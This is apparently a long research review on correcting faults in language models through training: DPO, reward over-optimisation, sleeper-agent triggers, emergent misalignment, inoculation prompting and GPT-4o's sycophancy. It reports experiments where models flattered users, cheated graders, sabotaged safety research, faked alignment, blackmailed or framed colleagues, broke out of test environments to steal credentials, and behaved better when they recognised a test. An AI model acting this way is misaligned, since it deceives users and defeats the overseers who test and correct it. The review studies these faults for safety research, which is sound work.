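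Here p₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives reply y to prompt x, and p(y | x) is the probability in the model under training. Σ sums over all possible replies. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. The penalty also keeps the model's replies close to the kinds on which the reward model is accurate.

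Suppose that the chatbot has only two possible replies about the umbrella shop, a flattering one with a probability of 0.6 and an honest one with a probability of 0.4. Their rewards are 1.2 and 1.0, and β is 0.1. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of 1.12 with no penalty. A model that always flatters has a reward of 1.2 and a divergence of 0.51, for a total of 1.149. A model that flatters 91.7% of the time does slightly better, with a total of 1.158, and no other choice beats it. The best probabilities follow from a formula:

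p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here exp(z) means e^z, and Z(x) is the sum of p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. If p\* is the model defined by the formula, training maximises β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of p from p\*. The first term does not depend on p, and a divergence is never negative, so the best choice is p = p\*.

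For the flattering reply, 0.6 × e^12 is about 97,650. For the honest reply, 0.4 × e^10 is about 8,810. Dividing each value by their sum gives probabilities of 91.7% and 8.3%. If the developer subtracts a penalty of 0.6 from the reward for flattery, the flattering reply's value falls to 0.6 × e^6, or about 242, and its probability falls to 2.7%. The table shows how much the result depends on β.

| Reward for flattery | Reward for honesty | β | Probability of flattery |
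| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Before training | – | 60% |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 91.7% |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.7% |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1 | 50.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05% |

A reward difference of 0.2 means that only 55% of people prefer the flattery, but it raised the chance of flattery from 60% to 92%, because dividing by a β of 0.1 multiplies every reward difference by ten before exponentiation. A slight preference for flattery among the people who compare replies can therefore produce a model that rarely gives an honest answer.

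The formula describes where perfect training would end, not how to get there. Because a reply consists of separate word choices, the algorithm cannot calculate the gradient by following the reward back through the text. Reinforcement learning samples replies instead and compares each reward with the average. In its simplest form, the update is proportional to

(reward − average reward) × gradient of log p(y | x)

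Suppose that 60% of the model's replies are flattering at the start and 40% are honest. With the penalty on flattery, a flattering reply gets a reward of 0.6 and an honest reply gets 1.0, so the average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.76. The update makes flattering replies less likely because their reward is 0.16 below the average, and honest replies more likely because theirs is 0.24 above it. If the model never writes a certain kind of reply during training, that kind never gets a score, so training cannot directly make it rarer.

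### Learning from preferences without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) is impractical for real text, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But it has the same value for two replies to the same prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss gives

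L = −log σ(β log [p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x)])

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lowers this loss by adjusting the language model itself. It needs only a fixed set of pairs, so the developer need not train a separate reward model or have the language model write new replies during training. Each update makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected reply less likely, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

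Before training, p and p₀ are equal, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. For the model that flatters 2.7% of the time, the value inside σ is 0.1 × (log(0.973/0.4) − log(0.027/0.6)), or about 0.4, which corresponds to 60% of people preferring the honest reply. DPO would therefore produce the same model as the penalty of 0.6 if people preferred the honest reply in 60% of comparisons. If they prefer it in every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the probability of flattery approaches zero, and the number of training steps limits the change more than β does.

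DPO's original tests covered models with up to 6 billion parameters, and the method has since become common. Of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed for power-seeking, 95% used preference pairs, mostly with DPO. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

### What the training leaves behind

At a rate of 2.7%, if a million people asked about hopeless businesses, about 27,000 would still get the flattering reply. Lowering β to 0.05 would reduce this to about 500, but no finite penalty brings it to zero, because the exponential function is always positive.

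The score also has to penalise subtle forms of the behaviour. Suppose that open flattery ("What a brilliant idea!") and subtle flattery, such as a comparison with founders who were doubted at first, each start at 30% of responses, and that the penalty of 0.6 applies only to the open kind. With β at 0.1, open flattery falls to 0.2%, but subtle flattery rises to 84.5%. The total is then 84.7%, only slightly lower than the 91.7% without any penalty, but a test that detects only open flattery would suggest that the fault had almost disappeared.

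The formula treats each prompt separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all prompts and trains on only some of them. Its behaviour on the others depends on how the parameter changes generalise. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that OpenAI admitted its safeguards worked in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones. The company later built a test from long conversations that were especially likely to go wrong, and estimated that its newest models were more than 95% reliable on it. Once developers know about a gap like this, they can cover it in training and testing. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare faults often have no test, which leaves their agents with nothing to improve.

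Anthropic had a similar problem with the test in which Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced the blackmail but did not improve results on a separate assessment of the model's conduct. Likewise, if a developer trained the chatbot only on umbrella shops, it might still praise a plan to sell sand in the same town.

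### Ways to change the objective

The simplest change is to penalise the unwanted behaviour, if a grader can detect it. Commercial training usually combines several scores. OpenAI believes that adding a score based on users' thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic by weakening the influence of the score that had limited flattery. Changing the relative weights of existing scores can therefore cause or correct unwanted behaviour.

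Developers can also write down principles and have a language model grade replies against them. For the umbrella shop, one principle might be that the reply should mention any fact that would make the business fail. This is cheaper than paying people to compare thousands of replies, and a developer can change the standard by editing a sentence. However, the grader is itself a language model, so it can misread a principle or share the fault it is supposed to detect. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude and aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it, but warns that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to the document.

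Training a model on reasoning about rules changes the training examples more than the score. Anthropic found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and that its best methods taught Claude to explain why some actions were better than others. A reason such as "she could lose her savings" applies to more situations than a single sample reply does. Anthropic also improved Claude's conduct by training it on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave admirably, even though these were very different from the tests. In a longer account, Anthropic suggests that documents can show careful thinking about principles at greater length than conversations can.

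Scoring steps instead of outcomes rewards the model for how it reaches an answer. If a user asks about a plan to open a shop, a grader could check whether the reply considers rainfall, local demand and rent before it gives a verdict. This gives the model more information than a single score at the end, and reduces the reward for a lucky guess. But the verdict might be a compliment fixed in advance, with plausible steps written to support it, and a grader that reads only the text could not detect this.

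Sometimes a flaw in the task leads to the unwanted behaviour. If a programming exercise accepts any program that prints the expected test results, a model can pass by copying those results into its code. Penalizing this works only when someone detects the copying. Hidden tests with new inputs remove most of the benefit of copying. In the arithmetic experiment from July 2026, changing the grader to require written steps alone ended the cheating.

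These methods all score or supply text, but Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, calculated rewards from a model's activations instead.

### Optimising an imperfect score

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which true quality falls as the score used in training rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of human judgements, as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained and tested smaller reward models on those pairs. Finally, they trained language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the 6-billion-parameter model.

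The smaller model's score kept rising, but the true score rose, reached a peak and fell. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the true score:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here R is the improvement over the starting model, d is the square root of the divergence D, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The improvement is greatest when d = e^(a/b − 1). When d reaches about 2.7 times that value, the improvement is gone, and further training makes the model worse than the starting model. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing.

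In these experiments, increasing the divergence penalty had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, because the true score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Random errors in the reward model explain only part of the curve. If the reward were true quality plus simple random noise, some replies would score highly by luck, so choosing high-reward replies would improve true quality more slowly but would still improve it. The fall requires another kind of error. One likely source is that a flexible reward model can fit a limited set of comparisons in many ways, as Prasad and colleagues note, and some of these fits fail on new kinds of replies. For example, a reward model trained only on moderate compliments may give its highest score to an absurd one.

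DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length, a simple feature that models can exploit, did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

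The usual defence is to collect new human comparisons as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them, which is slow and expensive. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes envelope sampling, a method that uses a small number of human labels before training begins. People who check the model's ordinary replies will rarely see the unusual ones that the reward overrates, so envelope sampling selects replies that would become common if the model were trained on the flawed reward. It gives extra weight to the less likely of these, so that people also check errors other than the most obvious one.

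One test measured a simple form of sycophancy. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and it could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. It chose the user's answer 3.1% of the time. The researchers then applied the formula for p(y | x), with β = 0.25 in this report's notation and rewards from a judge that favoured agreement. After this change, the model chose the user's answer 37.7% of the time.

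They corrected the judge's scores on 256 answers and applied the formula again. When those answers came from the original model, the error rate stayed above 33%, because 97% of them were correct and revealed few of the judge's mistakes. When they used envelope sampling to choose the answers, the error rate fell to 2.1%. The test involved no training, so it shows the effect of choosing better labels under ideal conditions.

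In a second test, which did involve training, a small model wrote medical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a judge scored how complete the notes were. Because the judge rewarded vital signs such as blood pressure, the model could raise its score by inventing them. The researchers had another model rewrite the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and then trained the note-writer with DPO. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the original model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. The labels came from a language model, not physicians, so the experiment does not show how well the notes would satisfy a doctor. Dandapanthula and colleagues also assume that the flawed reward is fairly close to the true one, which developers usually cannot verify.

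Choosing between training methods can also cause over-optimisation. For each fault, Chen and colleagues report the best result from roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat. Some of their agents tried to exploit luck by resubmitting the same method for another chance at a higher score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating the researchers confirmed. A test that is not used to choose the method gives a fairer estimate.

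### Training directly for the wanted behaviour

Nina Panickssery, who works on pretraining at Anthropic, has argued that developers who want a certain behaviour should normally train for it. She finds it naive to train a model and then adjust its activations or weights by hand using a rule of thumb, instead of looking for better data or changing the reward function. She cites the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human insight. Her view is notable because she also co-authored a well-known paper on steering Llama 2 by adding directions to its activations.

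She still sees a reason to keep working on control through a model's internals. Training gives a model a rich set of concepts, and a developer may want to use one of them to change the model's behaviour without knowing how to express it in a prompt or in training examples. Adjusting the model's own representation of the concept may then be the cleanest method. She also suspects that a direction found by comparing contrasting prompts may match the model's natural concepts better than training on the same prompts would, because a single direction leaves less room to learn something irrelevant. She presented this as a possibility to check.

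For the umbrella shop, her argument favours training. People can easily describe and recognise an honest reply, so a developer can collect examples and score them. The case for using the model's internals is stronger when nobody can describe the behaviour well but the model's activations appear to distinguish it.

Developers who train a model directly for a behaviour do not always get what they trained for. The model may learn to pursue a goal that matches the reward during training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, candid advice gets the same score in training whether it comes from concern for the user's savings or from a desire to please a grader, so the gradient does not favour either motive.

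## Controlled experiments on corrective training

Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing program that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Researchers could have noticed the difference only by moving the coin. Similarly, a chatbot that no longer praises the umbrella shop may have learned to be honest about bad plans, to be careful with the word "umbrella", or to behave well whenever somebody seems to be grading it.

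Controlled experiments can separate such explanations, because researchers decide what goes into training and can test the model on what they left out. The tests show whether the behaviour stopped and how far the change spread. In a small model, researchers can also check whether the components that produced the behaviour are still there.

### Toxic language in a small model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model, to write less toxic text, and compared its parameters before and after. To find a cause of the toxicity, they first trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, then searched for neurons whose outgoing weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. One of these neurons made swear words more likely, and another did the same for words such as "delusional"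 and "arrogant".

On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score was 0.453 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the first neuron's direction from the activations in the last layer lowered the score to 0.305, so this direction contributed to the behaviour. The researchers then trained the original model with DPO on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one harmless. After about 6,000 pairs, its score fell to 0.208, and it predicted ordinary text only slightly worse than before.

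Training more than halved the model's toxicity, but hardly any parameter changed noticeably, and the toxic neurons remained with almost the same weights. The model produced less toxic text because these neurons fired less strongly. The activations that reached them had shifted slightly away from the values that activate them.

The shift came from a very large number of tiny changes in earlier layers. Most neurons in this model are inactive on any given input, but an inactive neuron has a small negative activation instead of zero. Suppose the activation is −0.1 and training changes the neuron's outgoing weights by −0.001 along some direction. This adds 0.0001 to the output in that direction. Fifty thousand such neurons would together add 5, although comparing the weights one at a time would reveal almost nothing.

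Lee and colleagues conclude that training bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text instead of removing it. They suspect this happened because the penalty for moving away from the starting model favours many small changes over a few large ones. An unusual prompt might still activate the toxic neurons, so the training does not guarantee that the model will never write toxic text. Bypassing could be an advantage for the umbrella shop, because the developer wants to change when the chatbot gives compliments without removing its ability to give them.

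### Behaviour that depends on a cue

Training can also miss a behaviour that never appears during training. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models, which they called sleeper agents, to behave normally until a prompt contained a particular trigger and then do something harmful. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and even adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out a fault and train the model against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safer in tests but kept the fault.

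The sandbagging models in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game also depended on a password, yet training on a single correct answer restored their full performance on a test. They underperformed when the password was absent, so ordinary prompts exposed the fault and training could correct it. A sleeper agent misbehaves only when its trigger is present, which leaves training on ordinary prompts nothing to correct. How well a conditional fault survives training therefore depends heavily on whether the training prompts meet its condition.

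Such a fault may also be hard to remove after inspection locates it. Lasnier and colleagues, cited in *Conditional misalignment*, studied triggers that make a model switch to another language. The attention components that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those the model normally uses to represent the language it is writing in, so removing them would probably damage its ordinary use of that language.

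### From insecure code to general misconduct

A correction must generalise beyond its training examples to be useful, but faults can generalise too. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user made it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the model suggested theft and violence when users asked for ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. About 20% of its answers to a set of open questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 65% when the researchers reworded the prompts to resemble coding tasks.

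Training on secure code did not have this effect. On the standard questions, training on the same insecure code did not have it either when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model wrote equally insecure code whether or not its training examples included such a request, so the harmful answers must have depended on what the examples implied about why the assistant was writing the code.

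The effect is broad but uneven, and some of the unevenness comes from the original model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before the harmful fine-tuning could help predict how well it would answer each question afterwards. None of the learning schedules they tried both fitted the narrow examples equally well and clearly avoided the broad effect. Developers therefore cannot tell from the training loss whether a model is learning a narrow habit or a general one.

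A natural remedy is to add good examples to the training data. *Conditional misalignment* tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. The models were asked eight open-ended questions, first plainly and then with an instruction to write the answer as Python text. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Model | Share of insecure code | Plain questions | With the coding instruction |
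| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Adding even a small share of good examples almost eliminated the fault on the plain questions. With the coding instruction, however, the fault was still common when good examples made up 80% of the mixture. The models had learned to behave differently in contexts that resembled the bad examples.

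The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. By the same logic, a developer who mixed honest replies about shops into a flattering data set might stop the model from flattering users about umbrella shops without removing its flattery about, say, restaurants.

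### Rewarding models that cheat

The insecure-code experiments trained models to imitate prepared bad examples. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more realistic experiment that used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its own production training. The models could pass some of these tasks by cheating, and had learned about the tricks from invented documents or from the prompt. Once they had learned to cheat, they also misbehaved elsewhere. In tests, they cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

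Ordinary safety training then corrected the behaviour mainly in the kind of situation it covered. According to *Conditional misalignment*, RLHF on chat-like prompts eliminated misconduct on chat-like tests. However, up to 70% of the misconduct remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks on its own, which testing only conversations would have missed.

Two teams have repeated parts of this work on open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes training four models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters at the UK AI Security Institute. When the prompt described the tricks but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most settings. However, the misconduct did not consistently spread beyond cheating.

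In one of four tests, the model is a trading assistant that can expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned the tricks from documents did this in 65% of runs, but its rates on the other three tests were 2.5% to 5.5%. In one setting, the largest model's overall misconduct fell.

Golechha and colleagues also found a possible link with the divergence penalty. With a stronger penalty, a model more often reasoned as though it were solving the problem properly and then cheated without having mentioned it. They suggest that this cheating may be closer to a memorised trick, which gives the model less to generalise from. If so, the penalty might limit the spread of misconduct, but it would also make cheating harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning.

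Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, saw cheating spread more clearly to other bad behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code. Runs in which it learned these tricks also scored worse on a mixture of conversations and on two tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Runs in which it never learned to cheat did not score worse.

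### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Anthropic's most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which left the cheating in place and changed the prompt. Developers add a statement during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this case, and leave it out when people use the model. The idea is that training should change the model's general character less, because the statement already explains the behaviour. With the umbrella chatbot, a developer who could not remove some flattering examples might add to each one an instruction to flatter the user. The model could then learn to flatter on request rather than to flatter everybody.

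Anthropic found that telling a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable reduced the spread of misconduct by 75–90% in its production environments, and has since begun to use this method when training Claude. Jose and Stastny reproduced the benefit. One of their prompts told the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in their models.

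Teaching the same idea once, before reinforcement learning begins, would be more convenient. Jose and Stastny tested this by training Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model accepted this by every behavioural measure. It described cheating favourably, defended its view in debates and approved of its own cheating answers. Yet when reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, its misconduct spread more than it did without the documents.

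Misconduct scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents and from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs with them. If the documents made no difference, the four runs with them would have the four highest scores only once in 126 times. But the model with the documents was already somewhat more misaligned before the reinforcement learning started, mainly on the blackmail test, so not all of the gap comes from what it learned by cheating.

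A further experiment suggests why the documents failed. When Jose and Stastny used documents to link cheating with particular ethical opinions, models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions. The documents could therefore create a new association, but they could not override the existing one between cheating and bad character. This matters beyond cheating because a developer who questioned the model about its beliefs would have got the right answers but still mispredicted how it would respond to later training.

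Inoculation prompts can also become triggers for misalignment. In one experiment, *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. Without a prompt, the trained model showed little misalignment. With the training prompt, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

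In another experiment, the training data included answers in the character of Hitler, and the prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a prompt. They did so nearly every time with the original prompt, compared with 31% for models trained without it. Some also did so when the prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character, apparently because the words this prompt shared with the original mattered more than its meaning.

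Including reasoning in the training examples reduced the problem. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from false answers that another model had written without reasoning, the training prompt triggered misaligned answers 18.4% of the time. When the examples included the other model's reasoning, the rate was 3.1%. In such reasoning, the model typically notes that the user wants a wrong answer, which gives the behaviour an innocent explanation. In Anthropic's production training, the model writes its own answers and reasons first, and both may help explain why inoculation worked well there. No one has yet tested thoroughly whether hidden triggers remain after full reinforcement learning.

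### Cheating that stays with graded tasks

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers trained Hacker Opus, an Opus-sized version of Claude, on 80 production environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulations of recent security incidents, it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

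In other situations, Hacker Opus behaved much like an ordinary Claude model. According to Astral Codex Ten, it refused to help with a terrorist plot and resisted suggestions to escape onto the internet. It became willing to do such things when the prompt said that its work would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. Anthropic found no sign that it sabotaged research or tried to avoid being shut down.

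A model that adjusts its answers to suit a grader might tell someone planning to open an umbrella shop in a desert that nobody buys umbrellas there, then praise the same plan in a benchmark that seemed to reward praise. Many standard tests of character would not reveal this problem because they contain no obvious grader.

### Why the results differ

The insecure-code model behaved badly in ordinary conversations, while Hacker Opus mostly confined its bad behaviour to graded tasks. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the two models may have explained their own behaviour differently. Somebody who secretly writes insecure code for a trusting user is probably malicious. A model that tricks a grader may believe this serves a good cause, since it helps the model pass its training, and so may not have to think of itself as a villain.

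The experiments with reframed prompts are the best evidence for this view, because they changed the explanation for a behaviour without changing the behaviour. But the view cannot easily explain why Anthropic's models from 2025 sabotaged research when Hacker Opus, which also learned to trick graders, did not. One possible reason is that the earlier models had read documents about cheating, which can strengthen its association with bad character. Jose and Stastny suspect their own documents did this. Similarly, a model that cheats after a prompt has told it not to, as in one of the British experiments, is learning to disobey as well as to cheat.

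The training method may also matter. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning changed the parameters more and did more damage to abilities outside mathematics. Training a model to imitate someone else's insecure code might likewise change it more than rewarding answers it already sometimes gives. However, the study was small and did not measure misconduct. The models that Anthropic trained in 2025 also show that reinforcement learning can have broad effects.

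Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, offers another explanation, which distinguishes reflexes, such as an irritating writing style, from plans that a model works out over many steps. He thinks that reflexes carry over from training to ordinary use, while such plans appear only where they help the model to succeed. He bases this on his everyday experience with recent models, which have annoying habits but have never tried to hack anything while he was using them.

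John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes between two kinds of grader. A program that checks an answer can be vulnerable to hacking, while a grader that applies a looser written standard is easier to flatter. He thinks models correctly treat people as more like the second kind. Both theories are still informal, but they imply that sycophancy would spread to ordinary conversations more readily than cheating does. Evidence that cheating stays within graded tasks would then give little reason to expect the same of sycophancy.

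The choice of tests also affects how far misconduct appears to spread. The insecure-code model was about three times as likely to misbehave when questions looked like code, and Hacker Opus misbehaved more often when a grader was visible. Both conditions resembled the models' training, so the studies may disagree partly because some tests resembled training more closely than others.

### Spreading good conduct

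According to Astral Codex Ten, some people who work on AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, saw emergent misalignment as encouraging, because if a few bad examples can make a model bad in general, a few good ones might have the opposite effect. They had feared that training would produce good behaviour only in situations like the training examples.

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's test of the idea. The researchers wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. For example, a user might want a scientific conclusion to sound more certain than it is. The researchers mixed a small amount of this material into otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second model from the same starting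 point, with the same amount of computation but without these conversations.

The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training, including tests of deception, reward hacking and sycophancy. If both models were equally good and the evaluations were independent, a split this uneven would be very unlikely. But the evaluations overlap, since a model that becomes more honest will probably improve on several of them at once. The count also does not measure how large the improvements were, and the model did not improve on the other nine evaluations.

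Two further runs tested more strictly whether improvements spread to other topics. In one, the trait conversations covered only health, and the model improved on tests of reward hacking and deception unrelated to health. In the other, the researchers removed all conversations about health and science, and the model still improved on health tests that doctors had helped to design. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad medical advice can lead to misconduct in other areas. For the umbrella shop, it suggests that a developer may not need examples about businesses, and that training on honest replies to people who misunderstand their symptoms might help.

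Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to push the model back towards bad behaviour. Prompts telling it to adopt a harmful character affected it less than they affected the comparison model, although both responded equally well to prompts asking for more helpful health advice. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model also kept more of its good behaviour on unrelated subjects than the comparison model did. In that test, however, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. The researchers say more work is needed to separate its effect from that of the corrective training.

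None of these tests examined the model's parameters. The model's greater resistance to harmful prompts and training suggests that it did more than memorise polite answers, but Lee and colleagues found that behaviour can improve greatly while toxic neurons remain almost unchanged.

### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported on training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers or users do not share. They trained models to reason about written principles against deception before acting, and counted covert actions, such as withholding important information from a supervisor. Covert actions became much rarer in many tests, including ones unlike the training. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and models behave better when they recognise this.

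Training might therefore have reduced covert actions by making the models less inclined to deceive, or by making them better at noticing when deception would be caught. Only the first improvement would be sure to carry over to real work. A lower count on the tests cannot show how much each contributed. Hacker Opus shows how large the difference between behaviour in tests and in real work can be, since a visible grader was enough to change what it would do.

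Researchers can change only how much a scenario looks like a test and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. For sycophancy, they might present the umbrella plan once as a numbered benchmark question and once in the middle of a long, untidy conversation about the user's job. If the model is honest only in the first version, the correction has taught it to recognise benchmarks. This method works only if the model believes the untidy conversation is real, which is becoming harder to ensure.

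### Automated search for corrections

People designed the training in most of these experiments. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the automated researchers described earlier had improved scores on the target benchmark for all ten faults they worked on, and that their best methods also passed the checks on generalisation.

On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while methods from experienced researchers closed 20%. If the original score had been 60 out of 100, the agents would have raised it to 94 and the researchers to 68. But the agents improved their methods through repeated testing, so their advantage may come partly from having had more attempts.

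The methods also worked on larger models than those the agents used to develop them. The largest difference in size was 4.7 times according to the announcement, and 4.5 times according to Anthropic's technical account. A developer could therefore look for a correction on a small, cheap model and apply it to a bigger one, although the difference in size between a small open model and a commercial one is much larger than the differences tested.

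An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), produced similar results on a smaller scale. It was an agent that used fine-tuning to reduce sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). Such agents greatly reduce the work of corrective training for any fault that a test can measure.

### Small and artificial set-ups

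Researchers keep these experiments simple enough to run, and it is often unclear which simplifications matter. Jose and Stastny's reinforcement learning lasted 24 steps. A commercial model goes through far more training, on many more kinds of task, and later stages could weaken an early correction or strengthen a fault. Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues, who trained models on documents about good behaviour and found that the effects often did not survive later training and often did not appear in more realistic tests.

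Hacker Opus is closer to a commercial model in size and training, but its researchers deliberately chose tasks that allowed cheating. An ordinary training run would include such tasks by accident, among many sound ones. The resulting fault might be weaker, or it might only appear in rarer situations, as happened when researchers mixed insecure code with good conversations. It is hard to tell these outcomes apart without knowing which tasks were faulty.

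*Conditional misalignment* tested coding instructions and fishing trips as cues because its researchers had chosen the bad examples and knew what to try. A developer with an ordinary chatbot would have to guess the cue. Even with the right cue, rare behaviour takes many attempts to find. At the 0.41% rate that remained in the repaired insecure-code model, a tester would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one.

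Finding rare failures in records of real model activity is also difficult. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security evaluations for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which it had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. When Anthropic checked those in August 2026, it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

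## How developers have corrected faults in their own models

Commercial models are trained for far longer than the models in most experiments, and they develop faults that nobody planted. Developers correcting these faults face the same task as the developer of the umbrella chatbot. But they decide what to publish about their own products. They also want to fix faults quickly, so they usually make several changes at once and have no comparison model with only one of the changes.

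### GPT-4o's sycophancy

OpenAI finished releasing its update to GPT-4o on Friday, 25 April 2025. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI, staff monitored early use over the weekend and saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

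Before the release, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, although nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI trusted these results over its testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

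The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users like hearing their bad business ideas praised, a model that praises those ideas scores well in both.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it listed several changes, including the new score based on user ratings, better use of the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic. It called this an early assessment and described no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

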